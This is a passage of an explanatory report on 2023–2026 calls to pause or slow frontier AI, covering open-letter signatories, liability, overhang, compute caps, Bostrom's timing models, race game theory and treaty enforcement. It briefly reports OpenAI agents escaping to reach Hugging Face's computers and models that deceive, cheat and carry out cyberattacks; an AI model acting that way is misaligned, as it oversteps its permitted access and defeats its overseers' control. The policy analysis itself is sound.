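David Sacks has more influence over policy than either of them. He was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. In September he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, according to Hallas (*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

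Sacks does not object to companies slowing down voluntarily. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he answered the two companies by saying they could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it. He opposes exempting them from antitrust law because he thinks an exemption would let them form a cartel. He also opposes replacing product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their defective products cause, with a system of government approval. He believes the threat of liability and pressure from the market already discipline AI developers.

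Constantin points out that Europe is also strengthening liability. From 9 December 2026, EU law will treat standalone software as a product, so a victim will not have to prove that the maker was careless. But the EU is using liability alongside regulation, since its AI Act also lets officials take a dangerous model off the market.

Liability is a reasonable answer to harms that courts can measure and companies can pay for. It gives less protection against a very large disaster, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction. It can also miss accidents that happen before a sale, such as the Hugging Face attack. Victims of such accidents might have to rely on other law, such as negligence. Amodei's November outline would keep liability alongside testing, which would preserve the incentive Sacks values.

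### AI as a normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label does not mean that AI is unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, whether it is supposed to save humanity or destroy it. Their claim combines a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and advice about how to treat it.

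The prediction depends on the difference between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Narayanan uses programming to illustrate the stages in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers first develop a language model. Companies then build it into a product, such as an AI code editor, and some individuals start making simple apps with it. Later, people may change their habits to take advantage of it, for example by having software made for each user. Each stage takes time, and a model that scores well on a test may not make a useful product. Society therefore has longer to adjust than the pace of new models suggests.

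Based on their prediction, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, rather than restrict who can develop powerful models. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse, because restrictions concentrate power. This objection applies to a moratorium and to licences that only the largest companies could obtain.

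The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a much faster transformation, disputes six of their theses. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its members deny that advanced AI would spread slowly once it existed. Even if adoption were slow, that would be less reassuring about recursive self-improvement, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research at once, while a hospital may take years to change how it works. An escaped agent does not need anyone to adopt it either, and OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's computers without Hugging Face choosing to use them.

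The attack also gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience, because people were able to respond and recover. But resilience would not help against the irreversible disaster that supporters of a halt fear most.

*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique of the essay, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the speed of research inside AI companies is better evidence of whether the essay is right. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it in April 2025, before the events of 2026, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they planned to finish a book-length version in late 2026. If AI is greatly accelerating its own development, as Amodei now says, they will need to explain in the book why that does not shorten the time society has to adapt.

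## Who signed which call, and why

The five main calls drew different supporters, partly because their organisers invited different people. Anyone could sign the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 pause letter and its October 2025 statement against superintelligence. For the May 2023 extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety wanted recognised experts and public figures, and it screened names before publishing them. Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The September 2026 call for a moratorium came mainly from organisations.

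The organisers' totals do not divide signatories by profession, so the last column of the table describes the people whom organisers and reporters named.

| Call | Signatures | How the organisers checked them | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 1,000 in March 2023; later 31,810 | Email check, spam and duplicate filters, staff review | Academics, technology executives and some public figures; few people from the leading AI companies |
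| Extinction statement, May 2023 | More than 350 on 30 May 2023 | Email confirmation or personal contact | Academics, together with leaders and employees of AI companies |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | More than 800 on 22 October 2025; almost 65,000 by about the end of the month | Not stated with the count | Academics, business leaders, artists, religious leaders, politicians and former officials; some AI company employees |
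| Employee statement, July 2026 | 1,134 on 28 July 2026; 1,386 by 10 November | Reported as verified; method not stated | Leaders and employees of AI companies only |
| Civil society call, September 2026 | More than 60 organisations and experts on 29 September 2026 | Not stated | Groups working on rights, labour and the environment, with some individual experts |

The number of people who signed the pause letter is uncertain. In *Why They're Worried*, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec put it at more than 50,000 within two months, but the Future of Life Institute lists 31,810. The difference may be names that failed the Institute's checks. The Institute marks a signature as verified only if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration.

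These totals are a poor guide to which call is most popular. The 2025 statement gathered well over a hundred times as many signatures in its first weeks as the extinction statement had on its first day, but a campaign that accepts anyone will usually outgrow a list of selected experts. A rights group that signed in September 2026 counts once, however many staff or members it has. People also choose whether to sign, so the signers aren't a representative sample like the one researchers pick for an opinion poll.

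### Who made up each list

Elon Musk and other well-known technology leaders signed the pause letter, but Roose found few signatures from the leading AI laboratories. The heads of three of those laboratories signed the extinction statement, as did Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and James Manyika, a vice-president at Google, according to Time. The Center for AI Safety listed Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei as "AI Scientists" and Sam Altman under "Other Notable Figures", so its categories don't show how many signatories ran or worked for AI companies.

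The October 2025 list was the broadest. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, whose text gives the total as "almost 65,000", names eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of the US Congress from both parties. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. So did researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, though this doesn't show how many employees at these companies supported a prohibition.

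The July 2026 employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, shows more clearly where its signatories worked. A copy of the list from its first day includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. About three-quarters of the signatories therefore worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, although Google and Meta employ far more people. Recruiters and sales staff signed alongside researchers, so the total is not a count of AI experts. Almost a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, withheld their names, so outsiders have to trust the organisers that these people exist.

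Most of the signatories joined quickly. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) gives 1,273 "verified signatories" on 30 July, and the software developer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 at the start of August. Pielemeier's *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (2026) gives 1,386 on 10 November, so only 62 more people joined in those three months, even though Amodei published his call to slow down in September. Perhaps most people willing to sign had already done so, or perhaps the organisers had stopped recruiting.

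The September 2026 signatories came from outside the industry. Media Rights Agenda signed alongside other members of the International Freedom of Expression Exchange, a network of free-speech groups, and organisations and individuals from around the world.

Pielemeier compared the July statement with three other open letters from the autumn of 2026. Two were about outside evaluation of AI models; one had more than 200 signatories and the other had 141. The third was about human rights, and most of its 84 signatories were based in the "global majority", roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. All four groups of signatories worried about the speed of AI development and wanted independent oversight, but few people signed more than one letter. Pielemeier, whose organisation helps to lead the project behind the human rights letter, blames poor coordination. The overlap is also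 small partly because the July statement was for company employees, so most of the academics and campaigners who signed the other three could not have signed it.

### The same people across several calls

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have been the most consistent supporters. They signed both 2023 texts and the 2025 prohibition, but as academics they were not eligible to sign in July 2026. Geoffrey Hinton signed the extinction statement in the month he left Google, and the prohibition two years later. He left to speak more freely, which suggests that a job can keep people who are worried about AI from signing.

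Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement in May 2023 but not the pause letter. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance, but he supported other forms of restraint, including government licences for makers of the largest models. Roose reports that a week before the extinction statement, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues called for the leading developers to cooperate and for an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate.

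Amodei, Altman and Hassabis were not among the company executives whom the Institute named as supporters of the 2025 prohibition. Amodei signed the July 2026 statement. Altman and Hassabis are not among the leading names on its list of signatories, but both have been linked to its aims. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist who signed, cited Hassabis as a public supporter of being able to slow down.

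Treating these missing signatures as refusals would misjudge both men. The same caution applies to Musk, who signed the pause letter but not the 2025 prohibition, according to the business news site People Matters. Yann LeCun had not signed the extinction statement when it appeared. His absence does reflect disagreement, but we know that from what he has said elsewhere.

Some signatories changed employers between calls. Ilya Sutskever signed in 2023 while at OpenAI and in 2026 while at Safe Superintelligence. Dawn Song signed the extinction statement as a professor at Berkeley and the employee statement as a vice-president at Meta. Comparing the two lists by job title would count Song as a worried academic in 2023 and a worried industry leader in 2026.

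### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec wrote *Why They're Worried* for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the spring of 2023. They wanted to know why the less famous experts had signed, since the press had mostly covered a few prominent names. They emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses, and nearly every early signatory from MIT, hoping a colleague's address would get more replies. They asked each person for a half-hour interview and offered online forms to anyone without the time. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 signatories, who ranged from retired academics to chief executives.

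Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Several thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

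They signed because they agreed on a more general point, that companies were developing AI too fast, and wanted others to hear it. Some were addressing the developers. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others were addressing governments. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Still others wanted the public to pay attention. Joe Kwon, who researches how to make models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy with that even if the moratorium failed.

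Many were also more worried about problems they could already see, such as misinformation, voice-cloning scams, people growing attached to chatbots, and lost jobs. "Doomsday is not upon us," Vardi said. Gebru and her co-authors accused the letter of neglecting similar concerns, so some signatories had more in common with its critics than with its organisers.

Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was tiny and biased. About a quarter of the people they approached contributed, and MIT was over-represented. The Institute had directly recruited many of the earliest signatories before publication, and their reasons for signing may have differed from those of the tens of thousands who signed later. The interviewees also approved how the study represented them, which guarded against misquotation but let them soften what they had said.

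The study therefore cannot show what share of all signatories wanted a pause. But a few dozen people are enough to show that experts will sign a specific demand they do not expect anyone to meet, and sometimes do not support. So a signature on a detailed letter may not reveal which policy the signer supports.

### What a signature on a short text shows

A short text leaves more room for disagreement. When the 2025 prohibition appeared, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that it lacked details on how to carry out a moratorium, which would be difficult. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. By July 2026 Ball was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, and he signed the employee statement, which is no more detailed. This didn't contradict his objection, because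 the signatories were asking for someone to develop the tools, whereas a prohibition needs tools that already work.

In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) called the employee statement careful and "slightly vague". Seventy of the statement's first 1,134 signatories added public comments, which show how differently they understood it.

Several signatories wanted much more than they asked for in the text. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately.

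Others were much less keen. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a Google scientist, warned that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He still signed, because he would rather have a researched plan than an improvised reaction to a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

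Signatories disagreed on what slowing down means. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that it meant shifting effort towards safety, not slowing the pace of research and development. Lauren Deason of Meta said the term needed much more clarity and supported international cooperation to define it. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to govern them.

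Even the signatories who voiced doubts accepted that governments should help prepare a way to slow AI development, so The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* goes slightly too far when it concludes from their comments that signing "doesn't mean agreement". A signature on a short text is good evidence that the signer agrees with its least demanding reading. The employee statement therefore shows that employees at rival companies agree there should be a way to slow AI development, but not that they think anyone should use it now.

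Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and believed "they don't want a pause". Hadfield and Moore fit that description, but Carroll and Clyde do not fit it well. The comments don't show which group is larger, because about 94 per cent of the first-day signatories left none. One of them, Jacob Coxon, signed six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic over the industry's speed, but his entry on the list looked the same as that of a colleague who thought the current pace was safe.

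## Whether extra time would make AI safer

Supporters and opponents of a pause disagree first about how the delay would be used. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that people who called for a pause in 2023 always faced the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so researchers could not study those failings in them. He compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

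The AI researcher Nora Belrose had made a similar argument at the time in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She reasoned that engineers almost never get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they need to watch it fail, correct it and test it again. A pause would have limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well. As evidence, she pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and worked mostly on theory. MIRI led much of that work and has since admitted that it failed.

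Those years are a poor guide to what a pause in 2023 would have achieved, because researchers would still have had GPT-4 to experiment on. The argument could also justify waiting indefinitely, since researchers learn more from each generation of models than from the last. Amodei must also claim that today's models are now similar enough to the dangerous ones, and the attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that they are.

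The organisers of the pause letter answered Amodei's question by saying that governments and auditors needed time. Legislators did not need a stronger model to begin that work, and it was slow. California's law took effect almost three years after the letter, and the European Commission gained its power to recall models seven months after that. The letter's six-month minimum would have covered little of this, so the organisers' answer supports a much longer pause. Anyone who gives that answer must also address Amodei's complaint that lawmakers write bad rules for dangers they don't yet understand. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about superintelligence for decades, warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people might decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped.

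### One or two years, or many

Amodei would settle for an extra year or two, but Lifland wants many more years, even allowing for the companies' "nebulous plans" to speed up safety research with AI. Carlsmith puts more hope in those plans because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but he points out that AIs doing this research would need time too.

Whether extra time would make AI safer depends on how quickly safety research runs into diminishing returns. Bostrom assumes that research moves at a moderate pace until developers have the advanced system itself, then very fast for some weeks or months while they study it, and fast for about another year. It then returns to a moderate pace for several years before becoming very slow. On this schedule, a delay of a year or two that began once developers had the system would capture the quickest gains. But Bostrom chose these stages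 for illustration and did not measure them, and the gains might still leave the risk far too high.

Companies could start to measure whether extra time makes AI safer. Before a delay, their safety staff could list the failures they expected to fix. Embedded evaluators could check afterwards how many they had fixed and whether the fixes still worked in the next model. Anthropic's six-week delay would be a convenient first trial. If every new model failed in ways that the earlier fixes did not cover, Lifland's estimate would look more likely than Amodei's. Even good results would leave some doubt about a superintelligence, which might fail in ways that no earlier model had.

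### The overhang argument

Some opponents think a pause would make AI more dangerous once it ended. If chips keep improving while companies are barred from training stronger models, companies can train much more powerful ones as soon as the ban is lifted. Researchers call this potential an overhang. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates it with a hypothetical worldwide five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities that ends all at once. Capabilities would then grow extremely fast, or jump, until they returned to their earlier trend.

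According to Belrose, the computing power that a given sum could buy in graphics chips doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Existing models would also improve during a pause, because with cheaper chips they could use more computing on each problem. Belrose believed that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps in capability, which leave people little time to notice and correct faults. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she doubted that politicians would keep to a careful schedule.

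Her figures make a short pause look fairly harmless. After six months, the same money would buy about 15 per cent more computing, and after five years four times as much. If training compute triples in a year, as in the example in Anthropic's scaling policy, it grows fourfold in about 15 months without a pause. The jump after a pause would be larger if companies kept buying chips to serve their customers or kept improving their algorithms during it.

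Belrose assumed that governments would leave chips alone because so many other industries use them. Many advocates of a pause now begin with chips. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that people can stop AI but "need to target the chips", and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts both chips and research. Restricting both removes much of the overhang but makes the pause far more intrusive. Despite his worry about partial bans, Karnofsky thought in *We're Not Ready* that even a moratorium that left chips and algorithms alone might help, because it would show other countries that the threat was serious, though he had "very low confidence" in this view.

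History offers little support for the overhang argument. According to the essay on other technologies, there are no examples of overhang among them, which is a reason to doubt that overhangs are common. However, few technologies have been banned while their main ingredient kept getting cheaper.

Events have also weakened Belrose's premise that AI would improve gradually unless a pause interfered. By Amodei's account, progress has sped up drastically without one. If a jump is likely anyway, a pause adds less to the danger than it would have in 2023. Her argument still applies to a pause that stops large training runs but lets automated research continue, since AI models could keep finding better algorithms throughout the pause.

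Anthropic's postponed training run should provide some evidence on this question, because the company's other research has continued. If the finished model is as capable as the earlier trend would have predicted for its release date, the company will have caught up, and the same might happen after longer delays.

### How a fixed limit on compute loosens

Better algorithms also weaken a pause while it is in force. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a treaty that limits training compute and notes that the treaty would not really pause AI, because developers could still use better algorithms and data to get more from each operation.

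For a rough calculation, suppose the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft stays fixed while algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the estimate they cite. The table shows how many operations a developer using methods from the limit's first day would need to match a run at the limit in later years. The middle column uses the cited estimate, and the others assume that algorithms improve at half or double that speed.

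| Time since the limit began | Half speed | Cited estimate | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 years | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁸ |

At the cited rate, the largest legal training run would, in a little over two years, achieve as much as a run of 10²⁵ operations could when the limit took effect. That is the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. In a little over four years, it would match a run at California's threshold of 10²⁶. To keep the limit as strict as it was at the start, officials would have to cut it by two-thirds every year, to about 4 × 10²¹ operations after five years.

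Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. A limit might slow algorithmic progress, because researchers test many of their ideas on large training runs. Automated research might speed it up, and the cited estimate dates from before the acceleration that Amodei describes. Inspectors could find out by recording each year how much compute developers needed to reach the same test scores. Carlsmith adds that the same progress makes any chips outside the agreement more powerful, which could limit how long a halt lasts between countries that don't trust each other.

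The loosening complicates Finke's plan for ending an agreement. Finke would have the members set up an organisation that spends up to five years working out the conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on them in that time, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. But at the cited rate, better algorithms would have weakened the limit 243-fold after five years and almost 2,200-fold after seven. A treaty of this kind therefore needs a schedule for lowering the limit as well as conditions for raising it.

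### The cost of waiting

Every year of delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Bostrom's argument starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, many of whom a superintelligence might save.

In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has about 40 years left to live. He assumes that a superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

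The striking result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended people's lives by only 20 years, the same formula would put the highest acceptable risk at one in three. The model also compares launching now with never launching, whereas most supporters of a pause want to launch later or leave open whether to launch at all.

In Bostrom's fuller models, which deal with timing, waiting is worthwhile as long as safety work reduces the risk from AI faster than people die of other causes. If people have 40 years left on average, their risk of dying of other causes is about 2.5 per cent a year. The table applies that rate to four invented cases and gives the chance that an average person would live to see a safe launch.

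| Risk at launch if nobody waits | Length of wait | Risk at launch after the wait | Chance without the wait | Chance with the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 years | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| 25% | 2 years | 12.5% | 75% | 83% |
| 10% | 20 years | 0% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 20 years | 0% | 5% | 61% |

If two years of work halved the risk, the benefit of waiting would roughly equal the harm at the low end of Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent and clearly exceed it at the high end. Someone who cares only about people now alive should reject a 20-year halt if they accept the 10 per cent figure, even if the halt removed the danger completely, but should accept it if they are as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. The death toll from delay is therefore a serious objection to a long halt only for those who think the risk is fairly modest.

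In Bostrom's model, the best delay is usually a few years at most, and becomes long only when the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. If the risk is extreme and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch. Bostrom generally favors moving quickly until developers have a sufficiently capable system, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. That plan assumes developers can hold such a system safely while they study it, and the Hugging Face attack suggests that they might not be able to.

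The models also leave out future generations. In a note to an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the risk to humanity's whole future, and advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. In 2003 he showed that if future people count, even very long delays could in theory be best, provided they made extinction less likely. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the support for faster development in *Optimal Timing* abhorrent. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally want an earlier launch because they have less time to wait, so Häggström's objection has more to do with the size of the risk.

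Medical research could settle part of this dispute, though not the question of how much weight to give people who have not been born. Bostrom accepts that if therapies against ageing arrived without superintelligence, the best launch date might move back by decades, because most people alive today could survive the wait. If existing models produce such treatments, a halt that leaves those models in use will cause far fewer deaths. He also expects new medicines to need long trials before they change death rates much, so a short delay to a frontier model may cause far fewer than 170,000 deaths a day.

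### Would development start again?

A pause that never ended could do more harm than any of these calculations imply. Bostrom lists the danger that a brief moratorium becomes a permanent ban, perhaps through repeated extensions rather than a formal decision. Belrose is more worried about the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause, which she thinks could lead to permanent global tyranny. An overhang might prolong a pause, since officials who expected a dangerous jump when the pause ended would have a reason to extend it.

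Katja Grace, who studies forecasts of AI progress, finds it hard to understand the fear that a pause in AI development would become permanent. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares someone with this fear to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also thinks it odd to assume that today's society will choose better than a later one, which could decide to resume development.

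In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that recent AI progress has come largely from rising investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of investors. A pause would break that momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", leaving only the slow improvement of chips to drive the field forward. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

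This forecast is hard to combine with the overhang argument. Progress will jump when the pause ends only if companies are ready to rush ahead, and they will not be if investors have left and research is slow to restart. An opponent of a pause can fear a winter or a sudden jump, depending on the pause's length and design, but evidence for one counts against the other. A winter would also fall well short of a permanent stop, because chips would keep improving. At Belrose's rate, the same money would buy 256 times as much computing after 20 years, which could bring investors back.

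Past treaties give Grace's view some support. Finke reviewed eight agreements or sets of agreements on weapons and the environment, and found that several limits on major weapons did not last. Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, has expired. No country has formally left the Biological Weapons Convention, although Boris Yeltsin admitted that Russia had violated it. Governments seem likely to abandon a limit once they badly want what it forbids. But a ban on AI could outlast its purpose if most people came to see AI as they see biological weapons.

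The rules for ending a pause may matter more than these forecasts. None of the treaties Finke reviewed includes conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but reaching it is little evidence that AI has become safe, and companies can prepare to race when the limit expires. Progress in safety research is a more accurate measure of safety but is harder to verify. An absence of accidents is weak evidence because the restrictions may have prevented them, and someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could deliberately cause an accident.

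Finke's treaty would lapse after five years unless its members acted. A permanent ban is therefore unlikely, but the limits could end while the danger remained. MIRI's treaty would continue until scientists knew how to proceed safely, so it could become permanent. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause by a single company, which would resume training if its pause did not lead others to stop. Its capability researchers would move to alignment and existing products instead of losing their jobs. A company that keeps its staff and customers should find it much easier to start again, so how quickly investors and researchers return after such a pause would be a fair test of wolajacy's prediction, though not of Grace's, which concerns what people will want decades from now.

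## Whether rival countries could agree on a halt and enforce it

The most common objection to a moratorium is that China would keep developing advanced AI. After the 2025 statement against superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. The institute warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

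Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues quote this objection in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) and test it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, so they have an interest in the answer. However, anyone can check the paper's formulas.

### The race as a game

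The objection treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma, police separate two suspects and offer each a shorter sentence for testifying against the other. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify and serve longer than if both had kept silent. Two countries would face the same problem if each did better by racing, whether or not the other stopped, even though both would prefer a mutual halt to a race.

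Whether racing does pay better depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each choose to race or to pause, using five quantities:

- *Δ* is the capability gap, one country's lead in computing power, research and wealth. At zero the two are equal.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. At 1, a country that safely loses the race gets nothing, and at 0 it does as well as the winner.
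- *C* is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both countries pay it, whoever caused the disaster.
- *σ* is uncertainty about the technology. When it is low, a small lead nearly guarantees victory.
- *s* is the level of safety. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racing country wins.

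A country that races gains speed over one that pauses. For two equal countries, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the formulas give one country these results:

| Choices | Chance of a safe win | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff if *C* = 1 | Payoff if *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 69.5% | 12.3% | 0.57 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 18.2% | 12.3% | 0.06 | −1.04 |
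| Both race | 42.5% | 15% | 0.28 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 0.57 instead of 0.50 if the rival pauses, and 0.28 instead of 0.06 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries race and get 0.28 each when they could have had 0.50 by pausing. When *C* is 10, a country does better by pausing whatever its rival does, so neither needs a treaty to make it stop.

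Between these cases, such as when *C* is 4, each country does best to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. They could both end up pausing or both end up racing, depending on whether they trust each other.

A mutual pause serves a country's own interest when

*C* ≥ *W* × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × *p* ÷ (1 − *s*) − 1

Here *B* is (1 − *s*) ÷ *σ*, the boost from racing, and *p* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. With the numbers above, the threshold is about 1.6. As the table shows, racing against a rival that pauses adds 19.5 percentage points to the chance of a safe win and 12.3 to the chance of catastrophe, so it is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify, because it lowers the chance of winning by 24 points and the risk of catastrophe by fewer than 3.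 It makes sense only if *C* is above about 8.9.

The country that is behind is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time, whether both countries paused or both raced. The leader would pause even against a racing rival if *C* were above 1.4, but the follower would keep to a mutual pause only if *C* were above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader would pause and the follower would race to overtake it.

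### How much of the model is guesswork

Nobody has measured any of the five quantities. The 15 per cent risk is a loose reading of expert surveys, including the 2023 one that Scher and colleagues cite. The other values are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on them. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 2.2. The model also assumes a fixed exchange rate between safety and speed.

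The model defines a pause more loosely than the draft treaties do. A country that pauses in the model still builds superintelligence first 18 per cent of the time, and does so without risk. If pausing ruled out winning, a country that paused alone would leave the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent and gain nothing in return, so no value of *C* could justify it. The argument for pausing together would still hold, because each country's pause would still remove a danger as long as the other also paused.

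So the model only partly answers the objection. It shows that self-interest does not always favour racing, and that a government which takes extinction seriously should prefer a mutual halt. But under the model, such a government has little reason to halt unless it can see that its rival has halted too.

Penalties can help where fear of catastrophe is not enough. When *C* is 1, breaking a mutual pause gains a country only 7 per cent of the value of a safe win. A penalty larger than that would remove the temptation if inspectors caught every violation. If they caught half, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

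### Inspections and penalties in the draft treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early attempt at a legal text, borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The later draft by Scher and colleagues would limit each training run to 10²⁴ operations and put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council that could admit other powers. Other countries would join to gain security and access to AI infrastructure, or to avoid sanctions.

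Enforcement would begin with tracking AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, tip-offs from insiders and inspections at short notice. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Inspectors with constant physical access to the monitored facilities would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary registration would not be enough because each of the two powers would assume that the other was hiding chips.

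*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that a halt might need and grades how ready the technology for each one is. "High" means that no technological obstacle remains, "medium" that much work is left, and "low" that no working prototype exists.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Setting limits on training compute | High |
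| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting and continuously monitoring data centres | High |
| Moving chips into declared data centres | Medium |
| Defining and banning dangerous research on algorithms | Medium |
| Monitoring what AI researchers work on | Medium |
| Chips that report their location or enforce limits themselves | Low |
| Monitoring consumer computers | Low |

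By these grades, governments could start with human inspectors and add the more sophisticated chips later. But Barnett and colleagues conclude that most of the plans they reviewed depend on at least one measure graded "low". The grades also don't account for politics. Tracking where leading AI researchers live and work is graded "high", though many democracies would refuse to do it.

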